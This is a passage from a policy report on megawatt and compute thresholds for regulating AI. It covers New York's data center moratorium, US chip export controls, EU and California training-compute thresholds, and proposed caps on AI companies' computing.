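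EPA now argues that tighter rules would close old plants. In September 2026 it repealed most of the greenhouse gas standards it had issued for power plants in 2024, including limits for existing coal plants and a requirement based on capturing carbon dioxide for any coal plant that undertook a "large modification". EPA (2026) said the requirements would have led to the "premature retirement of many power plants", and it expected the repeal to help raise coal production for power plants more than tenfold. EPA made these forecasts in defense of its own decision, so they are weaker evidence than the studies of what plants actually did.

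## Data centers: New York's pause and other limits set in megawatts

Some states now set megawatt thresholds for data centers, similar to the 80-megawatt limit for power plants in American energy law. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62, which pauses certain state environmental permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. New York was the first state to do this.

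Hochul was responding to a rush of requests for power. By May 2026 developers had asked to connect almost 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers often file requests in several places and build in only one, so the total probably overstates how much would be built in New York.

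### Which permits the order pauses

The order covers facilities that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The threshold applies to what a center consumes or "can consume", so it measures capacity. A center wired for 60 megawatts exceeds the threshold even if it normally uses 35. Buildings on the same or adjoining sites count as one data center.

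The pause exempts centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that runs computers for academic research. A university could therefore build a 60-megawatt cluster to train AI models, while a cloud company might have to wait to build the same cluster.

The pause binds only the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, and only when the department has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions. Davis Polk notes that developers can still get approvals the department grants to anyone who meets fixed requirements, such as registrations. The order also expressly exempts local permits. A governor can direct a state agency, but towns have their own zoning powers. The order leaves those powers in place and offers towns help in bargaining with developers. A 200-megawatt data center that needed only local approvals could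 go ahead, though projects that size often need a state permit too, for example to disturb wetlands or run large backup generators.

The order's legal basis is unsettled, even for the permits it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists several open questions, including how far a governor may suspend permits without a new law.

Projects already under way escape if the department had declared their application complete before 14 July, meaning that it had everything it needed to begin a full review. Whether the developer has started building makes no difference. The legislature has passed a bill of its own, A11560, that does the reverse: it exempts data centers that begin construction by the day the law takes effect, whatever the state of their paperwork. Take two 60-megawatt projects that each still need a state permit:

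| Project | Under the order | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations laid, application incomplete | Waits | Goes ahead |
| Empty field, application complete | Goes ahead | Waits |

The bill's test protects developers who have already spent money on construction, but it also lets others rush to qualify. The bill passed in June and takes effect only when it becomes law, so developers have had months to start digging. The order leaves less room for this, because it took effect the day Hochul signed it and developers can't declare their own applications complete.

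The department can also require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves a data center. Kosek and Lee think this extends the order's reach considerably, because a developer can no longer avoid the pause by describing the building as something else (*New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, 2026).

The pause has no fixed end date. It lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on power, water, air and noise. Hochul's office announced a pause of up to a year, but the order sets no deadline for the study, as Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out. Kosek and Lee write that the study is due within 12 months, though they too call the one-year figure a target. In a related proceeding, the department has until 12 February 2027 to publish a proposal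 on connecting large power users.

### The legislature's lower thresholds

The New York State Assembly's bill, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), goes well beyond a pause and imposes different duties on data centers depending on their size.

| Peak demand | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| 1 megawatt or more | Counts as a data center and must meet state goals for energy efficiency |
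| 5 megawatts or more | A third of electricity from renewable sources from 2030, rising to 90 percent from 2040; prevailing wages for construction workers |
| 20 megawatts or more | A one-year pause on state environmental permits, then a public hearing before any permit; separate electricity and water rates |
| A new center of 20 megawatts or more, or a "major expansion" that adds at least 20 to an existing large one | Payments for home energy equipment, infrastructure and water protection in the host community |

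The rule for major expansions determines who pays the host community, not which projects the pause stops. It also allows growth in steps. A 30-megawatt center could add 19 megawatts, and later another 19, without either addition reaching 20. The bill requires no waiting period between expansions, whereas Maryland imposes one on nursing homes that add beds without a certificate.

The bill's pause may not stop existing centers from expanding, because it exempts "large data centers commencing construction on or before the effective date", and a center that opened years ago fits that description. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, but the order avoids the problem by naming expansion explicitly.

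The two pauses also end differently. The bill's pause would expire after one year, but the environmental report it commissions is due up to 18 months after the bill becomes law. The state might therefore have to resume issuing permits six months before it finished studying what to require of developers. The order ties the end of its pause to the study, which avoids that gap but gives developers no fixed end date.

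Both houses passed New York's data center moratorium bill by wide margins on 4 June 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Hochul's office called the bill complicated and said it needed more work, and the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* predicted a veto. At the start of December she had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, which was still making its way to her desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026). More than 100 people rallied on 2 December to urge her to sign it.

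### DataBank's second building

DataBank opened a data center in Orangeburg, north of New York City, in 2025 and wants to build a second one beside it. Its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the new building would use 15 megawatts and that the two together would stay under 50, so the order does not apply.

DataBank originally planned a campus that could have reached 90 megawatts. The trade site Telecom Ramblings described a first building with 30 megawatts for its computers, expandable to 45, and a second with its own 45-megawatt substation. Traster reports in *A Positive SEQRA Declaration On DataBank's Expansion Plans In Orangeburg* that by early July 2026 DataBank had halved the second building and dropped the second substation. If the first building stays at 30 megawatts, the campus now totals 45.

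DataBank cut its plan from well above the threshold to just below it, more likely because of months of protests from neighbors than to evade the limit. It presented the smaller plan to the town's planning board the week before Hochul signed the order. The cut also wouldn't have helped much with the bill, which would count the whole site and so treat it as a large data center. DataBank says it needs no permits from the environmental department to build there. If so, neither pause would have stopped even the original plan. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether companies are dodging the threshold.

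Other developers may restructure their projects to stay below 50 megawatts. Davis Polk advised clients in the early stages of a project to consider whether they could do so. Foley & Lardner warned that such a project could still exceed a 20-megawatt threshold if Hochul and the legislature compromise. Shrinking a project is legal and reduces demand on the local grid. It defeats the rule's purpose only if the developer builds the rest elsewhere on the same strained network.

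The largest projects would have trouble shrinking that far. The biggest data centers, called "hyperscale" in the industry, typically use more than 100 megawatts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so they would have to shrink by more than half.

Local review has held up DataBank's expansion. Hopwood (2026) reported for News 12 that the planning board had voted unanimously to require a full environmental impact study, and that in August the company had not submitted the study and the board had not scheduled a vote. The town later adopted its own moratorium, which does not apply to DataBank's pending plan, according to the public radio station WAMC.

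If the bill became law, the second building would add less than 20 megawatts, so DataBank would owe no community payments for it. But the 5-megawatt rules would still apply. The company expects the two buildings to use about 322,000 megawatt-hours a year, so from 2030 it would have to get roughly 107,000 of that from renewable sources.

### Bills, water and noise

In *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, King (2026) reports that Hochul defended the order by saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill". She also mentioned water and noise. The groups that signed a letter published by the environmental organization Food & Water Watch (2026) gave similar reasons for wanting the stricter bill, and added fossil fuel pollution and the loss of land.

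The most specific concern is that data centers will raise other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility with 200,000 customers spends $100 million on lines and substations for a data center, and the project is canceled or closes after a few years. If the utility recovers the money from everyone else, each customer pays $500 for equipment that nobody needs. New York is considering upfront payments from data centers and an insurance pool to cover such losses. The legislation would put large data centers in a separate rate class and charge that class the full cost of serving them.

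Neither remedy requires a cap on the number of data centers. A pause mainly gives the state time to write the rules before the utility spends the money, and this is the best argument for a pause. That argument is weaker if the state could write the rules quickly, or could approve projects now on condition that they pay whatever rates it adopts later.

Opponents fear losing investment to other states. News From The States reports that the Business Council of New York State called the bill's requirements "expansive and unworkable", and that the head of a pipe workers' union objected to losing construction jobs during the pause, though not to the rest of the bill. In a June poll by the Siena Research Institute, 46 percent of New Yorkers thought a one-year pause would be good for the state and 21 percent thought it would be bad.

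On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The news site Capital B found only one industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents there and elsewhere mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution. *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026) reports that Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's data center bill in the state Senate, argued that the election results strengthened the case for it.

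Statewide pauses have been harder to enact. By June 2026 lawmakers had proposed them in more than a dozen states, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay. She said she would have signed it with that exemption.

Some other states set megawatt thresholds without pausing construction. A draft Texas rule described in Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) imposes duties on new connections of 75 megawatts or more, and on customers that grow to 75 for the first time. A customer already at 75 comes under the rule again only if it adds another 75, so it could grow to 149 without triggering it. Florida's threshold is 50 megawatts at a single site, according to the Compute Law Blog. A customer with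 three 45-megawatt sites would stay below it.

AI safety plays little part in these measures. A separate New York law regulates safety at large AI companies and requires them to report possible imminent harm within 72 hours, according to The Highland County Press. A pause on data centers could still slow AI as a side effect, but how much would depend partly on how well megawatts measure computing and whether the computing moves elsewhere.

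### What 50 megawatts can compute

Megawatts suit a rule about the grid, because they measure the load a data center puts on it. But chips keep getting more efficient, by roughly 40 percent a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the computing power that fits within 50 megawatts grows like this:

| Years from now | Computing power at 50 megawatts | Threshold needed to keep computing power constant |
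|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.4 times as much | 36 megawatts |
| 2 | 2 times as much | 26 megawatts |
| 5 | 5.4 times as much | 9 megawatts |

A legislature that wanted to limit computing would have to lower its threshold almost every year. Even without new chips, an operator can add computing by reducing the power that goes to cooling and other equipment. If a data center draws 1.4 watts for every watt its computers use, 50 megawatts can run about 36 megawatts of computers. If better cooling cuts the 1.4 watts to 1.1, the same 50 megawatts can run about 45, a gain of about 27 percent with no change in the center's size under the law.

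A data center just below the 50-megawatt line can already train a very large model. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If half of the 50 megawatts reached H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations, the common threshold for extra scrutiny, in about 83 days, and newer chips would take less time.

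The largest sites are far above the threshold. Amazon and Anthropic's data center at New Carlisle, at about 1.1 gigawatts, is about 22 times the limit, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data center has been doubling every ten months. A company could avoid the threshold by spreading its chips over many smaller sites. This is awkward for training a single model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much easier for serving customers, whose requests can go to different sites.

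### Where the data centers go instead

Moving a data center to another state resolves a town's worries about its water, but it doesn't slow AI if the same chips run there instead. Users rarely notice where their requests are processed, and a model trained in Ohio works just as well in New York.

Singapore is the clearest example of construction moving elsewhere. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because it was worried about their use of land and power, and lifted the pause in January 2022. It then allowed new capacity slowly. In 2023 it chose four applicants to build a total of about 80 megawatts, when the country already had around 1,400.

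Meanwhile, many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had very few data centers when Singapore's pause began. By 2024 the research firm DC Byte counted more than a gigawatt of capacity there, including projects still planned or under construction. Much of this growth would probably have happened without the pause, because Johor had cheaper land and power and demand for AI rose sharply after 2022. But Johor is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with little delay, and at least some of the companies that built there had wanted to be in Singapore.

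Ireland's experience was different, because so much growth had already been approved. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to judge new data centers by whether their area had spare power, and the national grid operator indicated that Dublin would have no room for new ones until about 2028. Projects with existing contracts could still connect and increase their power use. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Some developers who could not get a grid connection planned to use the gas network to generate their own electricity on site, which a limit on grid connections does not cover.

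Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for a year from July 2019, then allowed them again in certain areas and with limits on growth. Large projects remained possible elsewhere in the Netherlands, and Meta planned a very large one in the farming town of Zeewolde, about 50 kilometers away. Meta may never have considered Amsterdam for a site that size, so its plan is weak evidence that the pause pushed projects elsewhere. Opposition to the plan led the national government to temporarily block some new data centers in February 2022. The block applied only to those that both covered more than 10 hectares and had a connection of at least 70 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt center on nine hectares would have been allowed.

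## Chips and training runs: legal limits measured in computation

Faster chips let a data center do more computing with the same power, so a government that wants to limit AI can do so more directly by measuring computation instead of megawatts. American export rules measure a chip's speed, while laws in the European Union and California count the total operations in a training run.

Nearly all the numbers in these rules are thresholds. A company that crosses one has to apply for a license, notify an authority or publish a safety plan, and can then go ahead. The export rules come closest to a cap, because officials by default refuse licenses to send the fastest chips to China. But for years those rules restricted only how powerful each chip could be, and China could buy as many weaker chips as it liked.

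### The chips with slower links

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect that October. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. A chip needed a license for export to China only if it met two tests. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with, had to reach 4,800. Its links to other chips also had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

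Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its speed multiplied by bit length is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a license. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but has links that run at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

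The link test made sense because slow links leave chips idle during a large training run while they wait for data from each other. But engineers can reduce the waiting with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using software its engineers wrote to work around the slower links. For work that fits on a single chip, the A800 was as good as the original.

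The Bureau of Industry and Security had introduced the rule quickly because, as it explained in its 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Those buyers still had about a year to buy redesigned chips that were nearly as good.

### Performance and density

The 2023 revision dropped the link test. A chip needed a license if its *total processing performance*, essentially the same calculation as before, was 4,800 or more. A slower chip also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a *performance density* of at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

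The density test makes splitting harder. Suppose a designer cuts the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimeters, into three equal chips. Each scores 1,664, well below 4,800, but its density is still about 6.0, so it needs a license. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and need no license, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

A lower tier covered chips with a score of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, as well as chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. BIS said some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

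| Chip | Total processing performance | Links (gigabytes a second) | Density | License for China under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 revision. The chip falls just short of the lower tier, with performance 1.3 percent below 2,400 and density below 3.2. It is poor for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a lot when a trained model generates long answers. The 2023 tests did not measure memory. The government began requiring a license for the H20 anyway in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer.

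### A quota for each country

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went further and limited how much computing power most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* placed no such limit on 18 close allies and kept the near-ban on countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country could import up to 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's limit.

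This was a real quota on quantity, but it had exceptions. Companies that met security standards could apply for separate and much larger allowances. Orders of up to 26.9 million points a year per buyer (about 1,700 H100s) didn't count toward the national total, so thirty separate buyers in one country could have imported as much as the whole quota without using any of it.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

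### Chip rules in late 2026

The Trump administration also loosened the limit for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance limit is more than four times the 2023 limit and is high enough to include Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, which makes it harder to sell a chip that is faster than declared.

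Under the rule, an exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. If it has sold 800,000 in the United States, it may send 400,000 to China, and more as its US sales grow. The limit applies separately to each eligible chip a company sells. The legal and security publication Lawfare calculates that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents under this rule, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

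Actual sales have been much smaller. Soon after the rule appeared, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling them in China. The small number of sales is therefore weak evidence of how strict the American limit is.

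A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that letting foreigners use computers over a network was not an export. Until November 2026, a data center outside China could therefore let Chinese customers use chips it could not have shipped to them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

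A new rule requires a license to supply such a data center if the seller knows the center will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. About 760 H100s have that capacity. At 40 percent of their top speed, they would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a training run.

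The rule counts the chips in "linked" data centers together, so that buyers can't avoid the limit by splitting chips among sites that share their work over a network. Several unlinked sites with 700 H100s each would not be counted together, but a customer would find it hard to train one large model on them. BIS also now requires licenses for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from those countries.

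Changing the license threshold doesn't stop smuggling, because smugglers don't apply for licenses. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia's chips are reaching China through smuggling. Congress is considering a bill that would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. Another bill would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding these measures to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

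### A limit tied to China's own chips

A fixed performance limit gets stricter in relative terms as chips improve, and officials must keep deciding whether to raise it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), known as the SCALE Act, would tie the limit to what China can make itself. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, John Moolenaar, who introduced the bill in April 2026, argued that "objective metrics" would treat American companies fairly while protecting national security.

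Under the bill, the best chip an American company could sell to China would be at most 10 percent better than the best chip China makes in volume. A Chinese chip would count only if factories made enough of it to meet a quarter of the demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries the bill covers. Suppose China makes one chip that scores 12,000 and meets 30 percent of demand, and a newer one that scores 16,000 and meets 10 percent. The limit would be 13,200, rising to 17,600 once the newer chip meets a quarter of demand.

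If no Chinese chip meets the volume test, officials would refuse every application. A Chinese chipmaker that wanted to keep Nvidia out could therefore have a reason to spread its production over several models so that none reaches a quarter. The danger may be small, because this would make the company somewhat less efficient and the Chinese government might not want to lose the American chips.

The bill's second limit is on quantity. By default, officials would refuse any sale that pushed the total AI hardware available to the covered countries above 5 percent of the AI hardware in the United States. The total includes chips those countries make and chips they rent abroad. If the United States had the equivalent of 10 million H200s, the limit would be 500,000. Lawfare estimates that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 in 2026. Even if China had no other chips, that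 would leave room for only about 50,000 American ones.

The first limit therefore lets in better American chips as Chinese factories improve, but the second lets in fewer as those factories produce more. The 5 percent limit would make it very difficult to achieve one of the bill's stated aims, which is to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their own market with American hardware.

### What a large training run triggers

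The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop large models but does not limit the size of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's *provider* (the company responsible for it) must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also apply the label to a model below it.

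California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. For most language models, a good approximation is

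operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of California's.

### One modified model under two laws

Developers often keep training a model after its first release, and other companies modify models whose files they can download. A law that counted only the first training run would be easy to avoid, because a developer could stop just below the threshold, release the model and then resume training. But if every modification made a company responsible for the whole model, a small firm that adapted a model for its customers would take on the duties of a large laboratory.

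Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold for such models, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. California adds the compute for the original run to the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, and has no one-third cutoff.

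Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a further round of reinforcement learning on programming problems takes 2 × 10²⁵.

| Who does the extra training | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | The model was already above 10²⁵, so its duties continue | The total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it becomes a frontier model |
| Another company | 2 × 10²⁵ is less than a third of the original (3 × 10²⁵), so the company doesn't become a provider | The total is above 10²⁶, but the company may not count as a frontier developer |

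The last cell is uncertain because SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Read literally, this excludes a company that used only 2 × 10²⁵ operations of the total. A court could read it differently, because the law's count includes the original training run.

If the second company used 4 × 10²⁵ operations instead, it would become a provider in the EU. But if two companies modified the model in turn and each used 2 × 10²⁵, neither would pass the one-third threshold, although together they would have added 44 percent to the original training computation. Most fine-tuning uses far less computation than this, so the threshold mainly matters for companies that do large amounts of reinforcement learning on someone else's model.

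### Compute outside the count

Neither total includes the compute a model uses after release. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many operations and will often do better on a hard problem. Its training total stays the same, so a developer could release a much more capable product without getting closer to a threshold.

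Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also keeps the total low. Suppose a developer has a 200-billion-parameter model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer uses it to write a trillion tokens of worked answers, which takes 4 × 10²³ operations, then trains a 10-billion-parameter model on those answers, which takes another 6 × 10²². Under the AI Act's preamble, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward a model's total, so the small model's total is 4.6 × 10²³, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. The preamble doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model, although the small model learned from the large one. The small model may come close to the large one at the tasks the answers cover, though it won't match it at everything.

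Specialized models can be small too. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a dangerous virus even if training it took far less compute than training a chatbot. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data and 10²⁶ for others.

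### A proxy and its purpose

Lawmakers who set these thresholds use computation, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for how dangerous a model could be, which is hard to measure. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

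A proxy can stop working because people change their behavior to stay within the limit, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A800's links. It can also stop working because the technology changes, even if no one is trying to avoid the rule. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train one year would need only 10²⁴ two years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as the one California's lawmakers had in mind without crossing either threshold.

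This may already be happening with Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which stayed below 10²⁶ operations by McCandlish's account. If the company counts operations the way the law does, those models are not frontier models under California law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them, but it has the same weakness in the long run.

Lowering the thresholds every year would keep up with better algorithms but would cover ever smaller developers. It would also catch models that are no more dangerous than before, because a company can use a lot of compute on a mediocre model. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

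Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. Compute suits the first step because a developer knows it before training begins, but learns what the model can do only afterward. It is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can partly check it against chip purchases and cloud bills. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations exempts almost every university and small business from testing.

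This is a good defense of the current thresholds, because a harmless model that crosses the line creates little burden for its developer, who does some extra testing and paperwork and in the EU can ask for an exemption. The filter is less reliable at catching dangerous models that fall below the line. The Commission can label a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but it first has to learn that the model exists, and the developer has no duty to report it.

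## Proposals to cap the computing power of AI companies

A developer that crosses a computing threshold in Europe or California takes on extra duties but may still train its model. Several proposals would go further and make AI companies stop, wait or pay when they reach a limit.

| Design | What it counts | Who would measure | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ceiling | Operations in one training run | International inspectors who track chips | The run is illegal |
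| Research ceiling | Operations a company spends on research in a year | Regulators, from the company's records | No more research computing that year, and a rising tax before that |
| Tradable permits | Operations, in blocks of one permit each | Regulators | The company has to buy permits from another |
| Compute shares | How a company divides its computing | Auditors inside the company | Chips go to customers or safety research, or stand idle |
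| Older models only | Time since a model finished training | Auditors inside the company | The company waits before using the model for AI research |
| Capability limit | How well a model predicts text | Not yet specified | Developers hold back until they show adequate safeguards |

### A ceiling on each training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence for now, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Countries that joined, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. Member countries would also move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into registered facilities that inspectors could monitor.

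A ceiling on training runs has the same weakness as the American limits on tobacco acres. Growers got more tobacco from each acre, and AI developers get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If a government fixed the ceiling at 10²⁶ operations, then after *t* years:

worth of a run at the ceiling, in today's operations = 10²⁶ × (yearly gain)ᵗ

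ceiling that would hold capability still = 10²⁶ / (yearly gain)ᵗ

The tenfold figure is very uncertain, so the table also shows half and double that rate, all after three years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a run at the fixed ceiling | Ceiling that would hold capability still | H100 chips that could reach the lowered ceiling in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10²⁸ (125 times the start) | 8 × 10²³ | 256 |
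| 10 times | 10²⁹ (1,000 times) | 10²³ | 32 |
| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁹ (8,000 times) | 1.25 × 10²² | 4 |

To hold capability constant, the government would have to cut the ceiling every year by 90 percent at the middle rate, 80 percent at the lower rate, or 95 percent at the higher rate. Each cut would make the ceiling harder to enforce. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, and an installation that large is hard to hide. A run of 10²³ takes 32 H100s for the same period, and those fit in four servers. The draft treaty starts at 10²⁴, so after three years at the middle rate its equivalent ceiling would be 10²¹, which a single H100 could reach in a month. This difficulty helps explain why the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

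In practice, a ceiling would probably loosen more slowly than this, because some new algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. But even if efficiency doubled each year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range, the ceiling would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to stay equally strict.

Chips and algorithms keep improving under a cap, and the progress companies can't use builds up. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this an overhang. After a six-month pause on large training runs, companies catch up quickly, and the world may have no more time than before at the stage when AI becomes dangerous. A longer limit avoids this if it lasts through that stage, but as the overhang grows, more companies and countries can afford to break the limit, and each gains more by doing so.

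### A ceiling on a year's research

The essay's own proposal is to cap all the compute a company uses for research and development in a year. Final training runs used only about 10 percent of this compute at one company in one year, according to one estimate. Much of the rest goes to experiments, where companies find most of their better algorithms. A cap on research compute would therefore slow efficiency gains.

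Companies would pay a tax on the compute they use below the ceiling, at rates that rise as they approach it. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units of compute and each unit costs $1 million. The first 50 units are untaxed, the next 25 are taxed at 20 percent, and the last 25 at 60 percent. A company that uses 90 units pays $5 million in tax on the middle 25 and $9 million on the final 15. It can't use more than 100 units unless regulators accept its *safety case*, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress, and raise its ceiling. A separate limit on single training runs would stop it from spending its whole allowance on one model.

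Regulators would rely on the company's internal records. As a rough check, they could take the total computation its chips can perform and subtract the computation used to serve customers. A company could cheat by recording research as work for customers, much as trawler owners in the Spanish Mediterranean sailed with engines more than twice as powerful as their certificates stated. The limit on single training runs helps because a huge run is harder to disguise.

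A company might also split into affiliates that each claim a ceiling, as some American energy developers built their plants slightly more than a mile apart so that they would count separately. The rule would have to count related companies as one. It would also have to cover a company's computing for its own purposes if the results help its research, for the same reason that Roscoe Filburn's quota covered wheat he fed to his own animals. If regulators based each ceiling on past use, companies would have a reason to use as much computing power as possible beforehand, even illegally, as Modi Rubber's higher limit showed. A single ceiling for all companies would avoid that incentive.

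### When a cap works better than a tax

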